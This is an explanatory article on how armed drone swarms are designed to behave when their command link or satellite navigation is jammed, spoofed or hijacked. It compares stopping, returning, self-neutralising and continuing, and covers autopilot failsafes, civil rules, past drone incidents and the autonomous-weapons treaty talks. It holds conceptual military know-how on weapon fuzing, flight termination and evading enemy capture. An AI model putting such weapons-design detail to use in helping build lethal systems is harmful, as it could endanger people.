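# How autonomous military swarms should behave when their command link may be compromised

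## What a command link does and how it can be compromised

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that coordinate with each other, so one operator can direct the group instead of each aircraft. A military swarm receives orders by radio over its command link and usually navigates by satellite, most often with the American Global Positioning System (GPS). Both signals travel through open air, so an enemy can block or imitate them. Commanders therefore have to decide before launch what the drones will do if orders stop arriving, or if the orders they receive may have come from the enemy.

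When its command link may be compromised, a swarm can stop and recover its aircraft, make its weapons harmless, carry on with the mission, or act only within limits that commanders set beforehand. Which response is sensible depends a good deal on what has gone wrong with the signals.

### What counts as a swarm

There is no agreed definition of a swarm. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) proposed defining it broadly as robots that coordinate their actions towards a shared goal. They found experts who would call two machines a swarm and others who wanted at least forty.

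Practitioners in Ukraine tend to define "swarm" more strictly. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, the developer Serhii Kupriienko uses the word only for groups with no leader, in which every member has full information about all the others. Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who heads electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, told Rozouvan, in *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*, that swarming means software coordinating a strike by several drones with no operator involved. He said such software existed in July 2026 but had not been proven in combat. Mass launches do not meet his definition or Zieliński's (2021). *Factors Determining a Drone Swarm Employment in Military Operations* does not count the thirteen GPS-guided drones that attacked Russian bases in Syria in 2018 as a swarm, because they did not communicate with each other.

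The systems armies can field now fall between the two ideas. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank, calls this "Single Operator, Multi-Platform". One person can direct about 100 drones today, whereas a 2007 study put the limit at five. For questions about doubtful orders, the broad definition is the useful one, because a single order, real or false, can move all the drones whether or not they plan jointly.

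### How orders and positions reach the drones

The command link consists of an uplink, which carries instructions to the aircraft, and a downlink, which reports the aircraft's status to the pilot, according to US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wording reproduced in PilotsCafe's *Lost Link (LL)*. Either can fail without the other. If only the downlink fails, the operator can still send orders but cannot see the effect of those orders.

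The uplink to a swarm can take several routes. The simplest runs to one lead drone, which assigns tasks to the rest. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli warn that an attack on that drone could cripple the whole group, although designers can arrange for a successor, such as the drone with the lowest tail number. Succession works when the leader has gone silent, but it helps much less when the leader is still transmitting under enemy control. A larger swarm may have several squad leaders. The operator can also broadcast to every drone at once, which removes the single point of failure but makes the group's actions harder to predict, because each drone decides for itself how to carry out the order.

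The last route is a mesh network, in which drones relay messages for each other. Militarnyi's *What is a Mesh Network and Its Role in the Military* explains that when one path fails, the network reroutes traffic along another, as long as enough drones remain in range to form one. Russia has used mesh control widely on its Geran and Gerbera drones since autumn 2025. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine warns of Russian drones using relay networks for long-range attacks* reported that by April 2026, chains of these drones were carrying control signals deep into Ukraine's rear. IntelliNews' *Russia updates its drones to hit moving targets using "mesh" radios* describes operators giving a Geran-2 a moving target that was not assigned at launch. An order that changes a target in mid-flight is therefore normal practice and does not prove an attack on the link.

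Relaying makes every message depend on other aircraft to pass it on. Authentication, a cryptographic check that a message comes from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has altered it, protects the content on the way but cannot make a relay forward the message. If relays in the mesh fail to forward a new order, some drones can receive it while others still hold the old one.

Satellite navigation has weaker protection. The FAA's *GPS Interference* summarises a briefing that describes the signals as very weak and easy to overpower, with no authentication or encryption, and adds that most devices accept whatever they receive. This applies to the civil signal. Military receivers can use encrypted signals, but many cheap drones do not carry such receivers. Drones also have motion sensors, which measure acceleration and turning to estimate how far the aircraft has travelled since its last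 good position. These sensors need no outside signal, but their error grows with time.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* that drones in a swarm coordinate by exchanging position data, so one drone's navigation error can spread through the group.

### Five conditions

Terms vary between professions. ACI's *Airport GPS Disruption Best Practices* notes that even the people who deal with GPS disruption have no common vocabulary for it. Five conditions matter here.

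The first is ordinary loss. Links often fail without an enemy, and Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, blames both built-in technical limits and the surroundings. Civil regulators plan for such failures. Sierra Leone's aviation authority, in SLCAA's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024), counts a link as interrupted when it is temporarily unavailable, discontinuous, too slow or of "inadequate integrity". The text carries into national law the international standards in ICAO's volume of the same title (2021), which took effect on 26 November 2026. According to ITU, the United Nations agency for radio spectrum, an interruption that lasts too long puts the aircraft into a lost-link state. A lost link is a state in which no valid messages arrive, whatever the cause.

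An enemy can cause the same state deliberately by jamming, which means transmitting enough noise that the receiver cannot pick out the signal. The target may be the command link, satellite navigation or both.

Spoofing substitutes a false signal for the real one. The FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2025) defines it as emitting signals that resemble those of navigation satellites, which a receiver may track instead of the genuine ones. The effects can be delayed and can outlast the spoofing. A drone can therefore navigate by a false position while its command link works normally.

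An enemy may also send its own orders. A forged command imitates the operator's messages, and authentication should reject it. A stolen command is harder to deal with because the enemy has obtained the secret key or the control station, so the message passes authentication. An enemy that gains control of a drone this way, or by steering it with false navigation signals, has hijacked it.

Finally, a member of the swarm may be compromised, meaning that a fault or enemy control makes it send false information to the other drones. Wang and colleagues stress that checking a drone's identity when it joins does not solve this, because an enemy may capture it afterwards. A captured drone may then behave normally for some time before it starts to falsify sensor data or disrupt the swarm's coordination.

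### Silence and falsehood

Control theorists divide attacks on networked machines in the same way. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) separates denial of service, which makes data unavailable, from deception, which corrupts commands or measurements. *Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Physical Watermarking* (2021) makes the same distinction and counts jamming as denial of service. Ordinary loss has the same effect as jamming. The other three conditions are forms of deception.

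When a link goes silent, the drone still has its last valid order, its approved targets and its map. These were correct at the time of the last message and can only be out of date, so the software can act on them without knowing why the link failed. But if the link may be compromised, the stored information may already be wrong, and further messages may introduce more errors.

A simple and common kind of rule is to return to the launch point if no valid message arrives for sixty seconds. Its effect differs in each condition.

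| Condition | What reaches the drone | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | Nothing, or fragments | Starts, and the drone flies home on a good position |
| Jamming | Noise | Starts; if the noise also covers satellite navigation, the drone flies home on motion sensors with a growing error |
| Navigation spoofing | Genuine orders, false position | Does not start while orders arrive; if the link then fails, the drone may head for the wrong place |
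| Forged or stolen commands | False orders that pass as valid | Does not start, because each false order resets the clock |
| Compromised member | Genuine orders, false reports from a neighbour | Does not start |

If the software discards every order that follows an interruption in the link, it will ignore false orders from an enemy who has just jammed the operator. But it will also ignore a genuine recall that the operator sends as soon as the link returns after the drones pass behind a hill.

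The civil definition of an interruption includes inadequate integrity, so it seems to cover both problems, but it helps only when an onboard check has detected the corruption. A stolen command that passes authentication shows no loss of integrity on the link. Telling the conditions apart in flight is a separate technical problem, and unless it is solved perfectly, the choice of default behavior remains open.

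### Three meanings of failing well

Engineers use three terms for a system that fails in an acceptable way, and for an armed drone they can point in different directions.

When a fail-safe system fails, it ends in the least harmful state. Under the definition in *fail safe*, from the US standards institute NIST, the failure might still cause a security compromise. Instrumentation Tools' *Safety-critical systems* gives the example of an infusion pump that stops pumping and alerts a nurse. It also cites nuclear weapons that launch only on command, so nobody can order a launch if communications fail.

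A fail-secure system denies control to an intruder, which can conflict with keeping people safe. In a power cut, a fail-safe electronic door unlocks so that people can get out, while a fail-secure one stays locked so that thieves cannot get in.

A fail-operational system keeps working despite a fault. An airliner's flight controls must do this after one of its computers fails, because stopping would be dangerous.

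If an armed drone loses its command link over enemy territory, it could lock its weapon and land gently in a field. This would hurt nobody, but the enemy would get a warhead and perhaps the keys to the command link. If the drone destroys itself, the enemy gets little, but the explosion and debris may hit people below. If it continues and strikes, the mission can go on, but the drone risks an unintended engagement, meaning force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack. The least harmful option also depends on where the drone is, because cutting power over a town endangers more people than doing so over the sea.

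Menon and Vidalis observe that developers are often unaware of where safety and security requirements conflict. Industrial plants face this problem too, and Control Global's *The clash of safety and security* advises each organisation to decide beforehand whether to default to safety, security or an operator's judgement, because there is nobody to call in an emergency at night. A swarm that has lost its command link cannot rely on an operator's judgement.

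### The possible defaults

A drone's default behaviour, also called its failsafe, is what it does by itself when its link is lost or suspect. The main possibilities are:

- Hold: circle or hover in a set place and wait for the link to recover.
- Return: fly back to the launch point or to another recovery site.
- Land: come down at the nearest suitable place.
- Self-neutralise: disarm, shut down or destroy the weapon by built-in means.
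- Continue: carry out the last valid order as if the link still worked.
- Continue within limits: go on, but only against the targets, in the area and for the time that commanders approved.

Designers can combine these in a contingency plan, a set of instructions loaded before launch that covers a link failure at each stage of the mission. Civil practice already uses a sequence. Under the older FAA wording preserved in 123ATC's *lost link procedure*, the aircraft first carries out its preprogrammed actions, and flight termination must follow if the link does not come back. 123ATC's *flight termination* defines that as deliberately ending the flight because of an unrecoverable lost link, loss of control or another failure that endangers safety. Simple military versions are also feasible, since RUSI judges that making a salvo of drones reroute or return when it meets electronic warfare is not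 a great technical challenge.

### Twenty drones

An invented case makes the choices easier to compare. Twenty drones, twelve of them armed, are 40 km from their launch point and 15 km from the border of a neutral state. Six of the armed drones have operator-approved targets, and the other six have none. Heavy jamming begins, and thirty seconds later a correctly formatted order arrives that changes the targets. At the same time, the satellite positions of two drones do not match the readings from their motion sensors.

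The order may be genuine. Perhaps the operator saw an ambulance pull up beside one of the targets and got the new order through using a relay drone at the edge of the jamming. Or the enemy may have jammed the operator's signal to impersonate the operator. Correct formatting shows only that the sender had the message format. Authentication would expose a forgery but not an order sent with a stolen key.

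The two odd positions are also ambiguous. They could result from spoofing, faulty motion sensors, or false reports from two compromised members. The other eighteen positions could be false even though the satellite and motion sensor readings agree, because a false position can begin with an error too small to notice and grow slowly.

If the six drones ignore the new order and strike, they may hit something the operator was trying to spare, but if they obey it, the enemy may be choosing their targets. Sending all twenty home avoids both risks, as long as their navigation leads them to the actual launch point. At 100 km/h, they are 24 minutes from the launch point and nine minutes from the neutral border.

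## The case for stopping: hold, return or land

In civil aviation, the settled practice is for a drone that loses its link to give up its task and circle, fly home or land, which are simple actions that the people around it can predict. Regulators, air traffic managers and autopilot programmers all favour this practice, and their reasons apply to armed drones better than one might expect.

### Why they want a predictable aircraft

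Air traffic controllers cannot direct a drone that has lost its link, but they can keep other aircraft clear if they know what it will do next. Crewed aviation has long handled radio failure this way: the pilot follows a route set by the rules, and controllers keep other traffic off it. DO-400, a US industry standard, applies the idea to civil drones. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that the standard's lost-link procedures are comparable to those for radio failure, but that the FAA had not yet adopted them as official guidance.

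People on the ground benefit too, because a planner chooses the route home and the landing place before launch, with time to check what lies underneath. Aircraft are also easier to get back. ArduPilot's *Failsafe* describes the lost-control routines in ArduPilot, a free autopilot program, as a way to make recovery easier and keep the aircraft from wandering.

Probably the best argument for stopping an armed drone is that stopping is reasonable whether or not a doubtful order is genuine. If the order came from the operator and the drone goes home instead, the operator loses time and perhaps a target. If it came from the enemy, the operator loses a flight, but the enemy has not chosen where the weapon lands. The operator can launch a recovered drone again the same afternoon, but nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building. The delay may harm troops who were counting on the strike, so there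 is also a case for carrying on with the mission.

### What the autopilot does, step by step

Many small drones run one of two open-source autopilots, PX4 or ArduPilot. Both deal with a lost link in roughly the same order.

ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* describes a failsafe that starts when the drone goes five seconds, by default, without receiving a "heartbeat". This is a short message that the ground control station (GCS) sends at regular intervals. The autopilot responds the same way whether the operator switched off the station, the drone flew out of range or a radio lost power. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes a similar timer that starts when the connection to the ground station is lost, with a limit set by the user. Handheld radio controllers have a separate timer. On fixed-wing aircraft, ArduPilot's controller failsafe also starts when control information arrives corrupted,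 according to *Plane Failsafe Function*.

A lost-link timer works only if the autopilot stops receiving commands when the link fails. ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe* describes cheap receivers that keep repeating the pilot's last stick positions after losing the signal. The autopilot then cannot detect that the pilot has lost control, and it keeps flying on an old command.

Next, PX4 by default makes the drone hold for a set number of seconds before it does anything more drastic, which gives the user time to notice and take over. The user can lengthen this hold for long flights, so that an intermittent link does not end the mission each time it drops.

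Then the drone carries out whichever action the user chose. PX4 ranks the choices from least to most severe: ignore the failure, send a warning, hold, return, land, stop the motors, terminate the flight. When two failures happen together, the drone takes the more severe action. If the user has chosen "return" for one kind of lost link and "land" for another, a drone that loses both will land. To terminate the flight, PX4 switches off the flight controls and sets every output to a preset value, which can open a parachute.

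Losing position as well as the link takes away some of these choices. In autonomous flight PX4 then works down a ladder:

- Return, if the drone still has a valid global position and knows where home is.
- Land, if it has only a local estimate of its own movement.
- Descend, if it has no position estimate at all. A fixed-wing aircraft first circles at a constant bank angle for a set time, in case its position comes back.

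In a newer version, owners of drones with parachutes can replace the last step with flight termination. ArduPilot's sequence is shorter. The drone returns, or lands if its satellite position is unusable.

Finally, if the link comes back, ArduPilot does not resume the mission. The drone stays in its failsafe mode until a person changes it, so a five-second gap can end a mission unintentionally. That is inconvenient, but it also helps against an enemy, because a restored signal alone does not restart the mission.

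ArduPilot's users can also tell the drone to ignore a lost link during a preplanned mission. DeltaQuad's small fixed-wing drones, which take off vertically, show why some buyers want that option. *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, in DeltaQuad's manual for government customers, lists a return after 60 seconds without a data link as the default and adds that many local laws require a return. But the company's military model, the Evo Tactical, continues by default if it is already flying a mission plan. Crews can fly it in a stealth mode, in which DeltaQuad expects the link to drop.

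At 100 km/h, a drone covers about 140 metres in five seconds and 1.7 km in sixty.

### What civil rules require

The FAA has gone furthest in the criteria it sets for individual drone models. The Federal Register's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) cover the Hummingbird, a 15-pound delivery drone from Wing Aviation that one pilot may supervise in groups of up to twenty. If communications fail, the drone must automatically and immediately carry out a safe action that Wing has chosen in advance and written into the flight manual. The manual must also state the minimum link quality at which the pilot has assured control, and the drone must not take off with a worse link. Wing has to show in tests that a pilot can regain control after losing it and can override the programmed behaviour to resolve an unsafe situation.

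The pilots' union ALPA cited reports of drones that had lost their link and flown away, and asked for a written account of every step the aircraft would take until no options remained. The FAA replied that its general wording already covered the concern. The Small UAV Coalition, a drone makers' group, argued that testers should not count it as a failure when a drone detects its own fault and lands somewhere safe. The FAA disagreed, saying that these tests measure reliability, so any landing away from the agreed sites fails the test point. As a result, a maker cannot win approval for a drone that often lands elsewhere, even safely.

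Under *RPAS Command and Control*, a certification condition from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), the crew should treat the link as lost once it has performed too poorly for longer than an agreed time. The system should also warn the pilot as the link degrades, for example near the limit of its range, so that the pilot can act before the link is lost.

The American rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight is nearly finished. The FAA published its proposal, known as Part 108, in August 2025. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, operators would need procedures for lost communications, and would have to report any loss of control or communication and any security breach that takes control of a drone away from them. Manufacturers would have to protect aircraft against intentional electronic interference. The agency would judge plans to fly several drones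 at once case by case.

The FAA sent the final text of its Part 108 rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. Harrison (2026) reported in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that its substance was not yet public. Congress set a deadline of 7 December, and Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the review was still open on 3 December.

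These rules show that regulators trust a known action, written down beforehand, that a pilot can still overrule, though the rules do not bind a military drone on a combat mission.

### Three times the default failed

Larger military drones have carried lost-link routines for many years. Three American incidents show aircraft that kept going when they should have turned back.

On 13 September 2009 the crew of an armed MQ-9 Reaper, a drone with a 20-metre wingspan, lost control of it during a combat mission over Afghanistan. It stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country towards Tajikistan. With no other way to stop it, an American F-15E fighter fired a missile that knocked out its engine. The crew regained the link shortly before the crash and steered the drone into a mountainside in the remote north. The Air Force reported no civilian injuries, but did not initially give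 a cause or say how far the drone had flown.

The cause is clearer in the Navy's case. On 2 August 2010 an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link about 75 minutes into a test flight from southern Maryland. It should have turned back, but because of what the Navy called a software problem, it flew on for about 23 miles (37 km) and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. After roughly half an hour the operators switched to another control station, recovered the link and landed it undamaged. The Navy grounded its Fire Scouts while engineers worked on the software.

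The third aircraft, a small Army reconnaissance drone called the RQ-7 Shadow, went furthest. The Army launched it from Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona on 31 January 2017 and lost contact with it. Soldiers searched near the base, assuming it had crashed there, but nine days after the launch someone found it in a tree in the mountains west of Denver, about 630 miles (1,000 km) away. Nobody was hurt. Mark was referring to this case in *What Happens When a Drone Loses Its Way?* when noting that drones normally return by themselves, but not always. News accounts at the time gave no cause or fix, so it is hard to say whether the return routine failed to start or started and went wrong.

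Defenders of stopping can fairly say that none of these incidents counts against stopping as the default, since a Fire Scout that had turned round as designed would have caused no trouble. The incidents do count against relying on one piece of software to carry out that default. The Fire Scout returned because a second control station was able to reach it, and the Reaper had to be brought down by a fighter.

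Small drones have similar weaknesses, mostly in their settings. ArduPilot's ground-station failsafe stays inactive if no ground station has ever connected. PX4 can send a drone home when it has only enough battery time left for the trip, but if nobody has entered the battery's capacity, this function may never start, and no warning appears. PX4 also has two virtual fences, one inside the other, as a backstop. A drone can hold when it crosses the inner fence and terminate its flight if it still crosses the outer one. Termination is off by default because it is itself dangerous.

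### Where the position is weak

A drone can return reliably only if it knows where it is. PX4 switches from "return" to "land" when the position estimate becomes invalid, which happens when data stop arriving or, for hovering aircraft, when the estimated error grows too large. A convincing false position triggers neither condition. PX4 can compare two satellite receivers on the same drone, but they will agree if both pick up the same false signal. For fixed-wing aircraft, PX4 never strictly invalidates the position while an airspeed sensor still works, so unless the owner has set a separate accuracy limit, the aircraft may fly a long way home on a worsening estimate. If the wind has changed by 20 km/h since the last good fix and the drone cannot detect the change, it will be 8 km off after a 24-minute flight.

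The usual reply is that every alternative also requires a drone to know its position, and that a wrong position does less harm when the drone is trying to land than when it is trying to hit something. That seems right but incomplete. A drone can also use a compass to fly roughly back the way it came until it leaves the jammed area, then look for a reliable position fix.

**Battery.** Holding uses battery that the drone needs to fly home. A drone with 40 minutes of battery that needs 24 to get back can hold for at most 16, and for less if it keeps a margin for wind. If it holds inside the jammed area, it may be waiting for a link that cannot return. DeltaQuad warns that a drone that loses its link while paused, with its link failsafe switched off, will circle until the low-battery failsafe starts. Most autopilot makers would answer that holding is a pause before returning and that the battery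 check ends it. This works if the check is set up properly.

Enemy troops can capture an armed drone that lands among them and use it to their advantage. Civil practice offers little guidance here because it assumes that whoever finds a drone will return it. Military planners can reduce the problem by loading several recovery sites on their own side of the front, so that the drone lands on the spot only as a last resort, and by having it erase its command-link keys when it touches down. The enemy will still capture some drones, which is the main reason armies consider self-destruction.

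If twenty drones lose the link at once, they will all turn for home together. In a typical return, such as the DeltaQuad's, the aircraft flies straight to the landing site at a set altitude, so drones with the same site and altitude will all head for the same point. Giving each drone its own level solves this, but with 20 metres between levels the top drone flies 380 metres above the bottom one, where enemy air defences can see it more easily. The civil ceiling of 400 feet would leave room for only six levels at that spacing.

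Returning drones also need time to land. With one landing site and a minute for each drone, the last of the twenty would land 43 minutes after turning back, and the final three would exhaust their 40-minute batteries before their turn. Planners can prevent this by using several sites, but they have to arrange it before launch, because a swarm that cannot communicate cannot organise a queue. They must also tell their own air defence crews, who would otherwise see a formation of armed drones approaching from enemy territory.

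An enemy could cause the stop on purpose, but that risk applies to any default the enemy knows about.

### What the twenty drones would do

In the invented case, the order to change targets arrives thirty seconds after the jamming starts, so what follows depends mostly on how long the drones wait before reacting to a lost link. With a five-second limit and ArduPilot's rules, they are already about 700 metres along the way home when the order arrives. Neither the restored signal nor a new target list alone turns them round, because someone would have to command a change of mode. With a sixty-second limit, the drones have not yet reacted. The order resets the clock, and the six drones with approved targets take the new ones, whoever chose them. The case for stopping therefore supports a short limit and a rule that, after any break in the link, the drones obey orders to hold, return or land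 but no order to strike until the operator has re-established control. A forged recall would still work under this rule, but it would end the mission without directly hurting anyone.

A strength of stopping is that it can protect bystanders even when the drones haven't interpreted the message. If the order was genuine and the operator was trying to spare an ambulance beside one of the targets, returning home spares it.

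The eighteen drones whose position readings agree fly home at separate heights to several landing sites. Their satellite positions may be false, so they should compare the direction of "home" with the reverse of the compass heading they flew out on. If the two disagree badly, the compass is the safer guide. A time limit would not protect the neutral state, because a drone flying the wrong way could cross the border long before the trip home was due to end.

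The two drones with mismatched positions are the hardest to plan for. They can land where they are with their weapons locked, but the enemy will probably collect them. Or they can try to get home on compass and motion sensors and risk coming down kilometres from where they should. Trying to get home looks better over empty country and landing looks better near the border, so the planner has to write the choice into the contingency plan for each stretch of the route.

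Holding, returning and landing all depend on the drone being able to land safely. Many armed drones are themselves munitions, built to fly into a target, and some have no safe way to land with a live warhead. Returning is not really an option for those drones, and the weapon has to be made harmless before they stop.

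## The case for making the weapon harmless

When a munition has no safe way to land, its owners have to decide what happens to the warhead. Many lawyers, mine-clearance groups and safety engineers start from the principle that a weapon nobody controls should no longer be able to explode among people its owners never chose to attack, even if it stays in the air for a while or someone finds it later. It hardly matters whether control was lost because of a jammer, a broken radio or the operator's death.

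### Mines, torpedoes and the one-hour rule

The principle entered treaty law in 1907, in the eighth Hague Convention, on submarine contact mines. Article 1 forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless these become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes when they have missed their target. Nobody could send a mine an order in 1907, so manufacturers had to build the change into the weapon. The rule suits a drone whose radio has failed because that drone cannot receive orders either.

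For drones, though, the one-hour limit would have to be cut to minutes or seconds. A mine drifting at one knot moves less than 2 km in an hour, while a drone flying at 100 km/h could cross a small country.

Article 3 is less strict about anchored mines, which stay where the navy put them. The warring states promise to do their utmost to make these mines harmless within a limited time. If they stop monitoring the mines, they must announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allow. A warning can partly replace making a weapon harmless when the weapon stays in place, but an army that has lost track of a drone doesn't know which area to warn people about.

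The Convention has been weak as law because it applies only if every state in the war is a party. *1907 Hague Convention VIII* concludes that the Convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, but that it influenced the customary law on sea mines, which binds states without a treaty. Drifting mines are still a danger. In March 2022, Turkish navy divers defused one near the Bosphorus, and Russia and Ukraine blamed each other for mines adrift in the Black Sea.

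In 1996 states set numerical standards for making some mines harmless in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as landmines and incendiaries. When aircraft or artillery scatter anti-personnel mines from a distance, no more than 10% of those activated may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, and the two mechanisms together must leave no more than one mine in a thousand working after 120 days.

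Out of a thousand mines, then, up to a hundred may remain after the first month, and the backup has to disable at least 99 of those. A mechanism that works 90% of the time and a backup that works 99% of the time are together 99.9% reliable, as long as the same fault cannot stop both. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the Protocol requires such mechanisms only to the extent feasible.

The Protocol defines self-destruction as destroying the munition and self-neutralisation, in a narrow sense, as leaving it whole but inoperable. In its terms, self-deactivation irreversibly uses up a part that the munition needs, such as a battery.

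Self-deactivation is the most useful of these when an enemy may be sending orders over the link, because no order, genuine or forged, can recharge a dead battery. A drone's fuze could run on a timer that starts at launch and cannot be extended by radio. The fuze would then expire even if the enemy had stolen the operator's cryptographic keys.

### What the Geneva talks did with the wording

The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) has discussed autonomous weapons under the same convention since 2017. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, lists measures by which states "should" keep human judgement and control over such weapons. One measure is to make sure that operators can switch the weapons off promptly, to build in "self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization mechanisms", or to do both.

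Deactivating a drone from the ground takes a working link, so it fails when an enemy jams the swarm. Only the built-in mechanisms would still work, but the "and/or" wording means a state could comply without fitting any.

The text may also not cover every drone in a swarm. It describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, on 4 September 2026 the group's chair distinguished between a class of targets within which the machine chooses and a specific group that the attackers have chosen themselves. A drone sent at one vehicle that an operator has approved is probably not covered, though it can lose its link just as easily.

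The group adopted its final report that day, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In the final week, states and campaigners mostly argued over whether the listed measures, including self-destruction, should be binding. In the debate transcribed as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots feared that the measures had become an "optional menu". India thought they needed more discussion to be workable in operations. Ukraine, which probably has more to lose than anyone from a bad rule about drones, accepted the text and asked for no substantive changes.

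Support for going further was broad. In September 2025, Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). By the end of the group's March session, the number had passed 70 (Varella, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross also backed the draft, and urged states to keep every element and negotiate a binding instrument in 2027 (ICRC, 2026).

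The resistance came from a few states with large arsenals or growing drone industries:

- Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the September preparatory meeting.
- The United States rejected the term "human control" in March. Varella reports that its delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.
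- Turkey joined the consensus in September, but put on record that the text created no legal obligations and should not lead to a binding instrument.

The Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Most states wanted one, and seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led a push to negotiate the treaty within a year, but all 128 parties have to agree. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying the Guardian's reporting, says that after Russian objections the conference asked states only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames American as well as Russian opposition. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that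 the talks will run until 2028.

No treaty requires an armed drone to make itself harmless when its link fails. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have not restricted a weapon since the 1996 mine protocol, although they agreed rules on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003. For now, each army decides for itself. American policy, for instance, requires an autonomous weapon to end an engagement or ask its operator for further input if it cannot complete the engagement as commanders intended.

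### How a weapon makes itself harmless

Test ranges have the longest experience of ending flights on purpose, because a rocket that goes off course can quickly reach a town. Their flight termination systems have their own receivers, batteries and wiring, so that whatever breaks the flight computer does not also disable them. American launch rules require the onboard part of the system to have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence.

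Many small drones lack this independence. In PX4, the same autopilot that may have failed also handles termination. When the Fire Scout strayed towards Washington in 2010, its return routine had failed, and a termination routine inside the same faulty software might have failed too. A separate unit adds weight and cost, so manufacturers of cheap attack drones have good reason to leave it out.

Some newer rockets need no termination command. Since 2017, SpaceX's Falcon 9 has used an onboard system that compares the rocket's position with limits that engineers load before launch. This removes the command an enemy might forge, but the system depends on accurate position data. On a drone, false navigation signals could make such a system fire over the wrong place or fail to fire.

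A termination system can fail to fire when it should, or fire when it should not. Suppose a drone carries two independent receivers, each of which misses a genuine command once in 100 times and fires wrongly once in 1,000 flights. If either receiver alone can end the flight, the system misses only one genuine command in 10,000, but wrongful firings double to two in 1,000 flights. If both have to agree, wrongful firings fall to one in a million flights, but the system misses about one genuine command in 50. Rocket ranges accept some wrongful firings because a miss could kill people and a false alarm destroys only a rocket. An army that needs the strike may well require both receivers to agree.

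Ending the flight and disarming the warhead are separate steps. A fuze keeps a small, sensitive charge apart from the main explosive until sensors detect conditions that normally occur only in a launch. American design standards require at least two independent safeguards against accidental arming. To disarm the warhead in flight, the fuze has to separate the charges again or drain the energy that would set off the sensitive one. Some fuzes cannot be disarmed once armed, so the buyer has to ask for one that can be.

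| Measure | Can the operator undo it in flight? | What the enemy may find | Danger on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the weapon | Yes, if the design allows it | Whole drone and working warhead | Explosive behind a lock that may fail |
| Disable the fuze for good | No | Whole drone and explosive charge | Explosive that is much harder to set off |
| Destroy the drone in the air | No | Fragments | Blast and falling debris |
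| Erase keys and data | No | Hardware without its secrets | None from the erasure itself |

Loitering munitions, which circle until an operator picks a target, often have an abort function. The operator of AeroVironment's Switchblade can call off an attack seconds before impact and choose another target. Elbit's SkyStriker can fly back and land if it finds nothing to attack.

An abort button does nothing when the link is down. Designers can instead lock the weapon unless it continues to receive the operator's consent, which lapses after a few seconds of silence. But any jammer near the target then protects it, so armies that fight under heavy jamming dislike this arrangement.

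An enemy who recovers a drone with a harmless warhead still gets the data in its memory, which can include the command link keys, the target list, the recovery sites and the contingency plan. A falling drone has no time to overwrite gigabytes, so the usual method is to encrypt all the data and delete only the encryption key, which may be 32 bytes long. If the key is stored in memory that goes blank without power, a crash that cuts the power will also erase it.

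It is better still for the drones to carry few secrets. The operator can digitally sign each order with a private key that stays on the ground, and the drones can check the signature with a public key, which a captor cannot use to forge orders. The drones also need keys to recognise each other, and if each drone has its own, capturing one does not expose the others' keys.

Automatic erasure has an advantage over relying on people, who may not finish the job in an emergency. In April 2001 the crew of an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft, damaged in a collision with a Chinese fighter, tried to destroy their secret equipment and papers before an emergency landing in China, but much of the material survived. Erasure has to come late in the sequence, because a drone that has deleted its keys can no longer authenticate a recall order. It also doesn't protect the aircraft's shape, sensors and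 materials, which were part of what Iran gained in 2011 when it captured an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone largely intact.

### Forged commands, debris, duds and false alarms

An enemy could also forge a command that destroys the swarm, and so bring down twenty drones with one message. Defenders of self-neutralisation reply that the termination command can have its own receiver and key, and that a forged termination destroys aircraft, whereas a forged strike order can kill people. The second reply somewhat understates the danger to people on the ground, because an enemy who controls when the drones are destroyed also has some control over where the wreckage falls. A weapon that disables itself after a set time avoids the problem because there is no command to forge.

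Wreckage is dangerous even when no enemy has interfered with the drone. A drone that loses power at 120 metres while flying at 100 km/h falls for about five seconds. Without air resistance, it would land 140 metres further on and hit the ground at about 200 km/h. Air resistance reduces both figures. Blowing the drone up in the air replaces one heavy object with many lighter ones and adds a blast.

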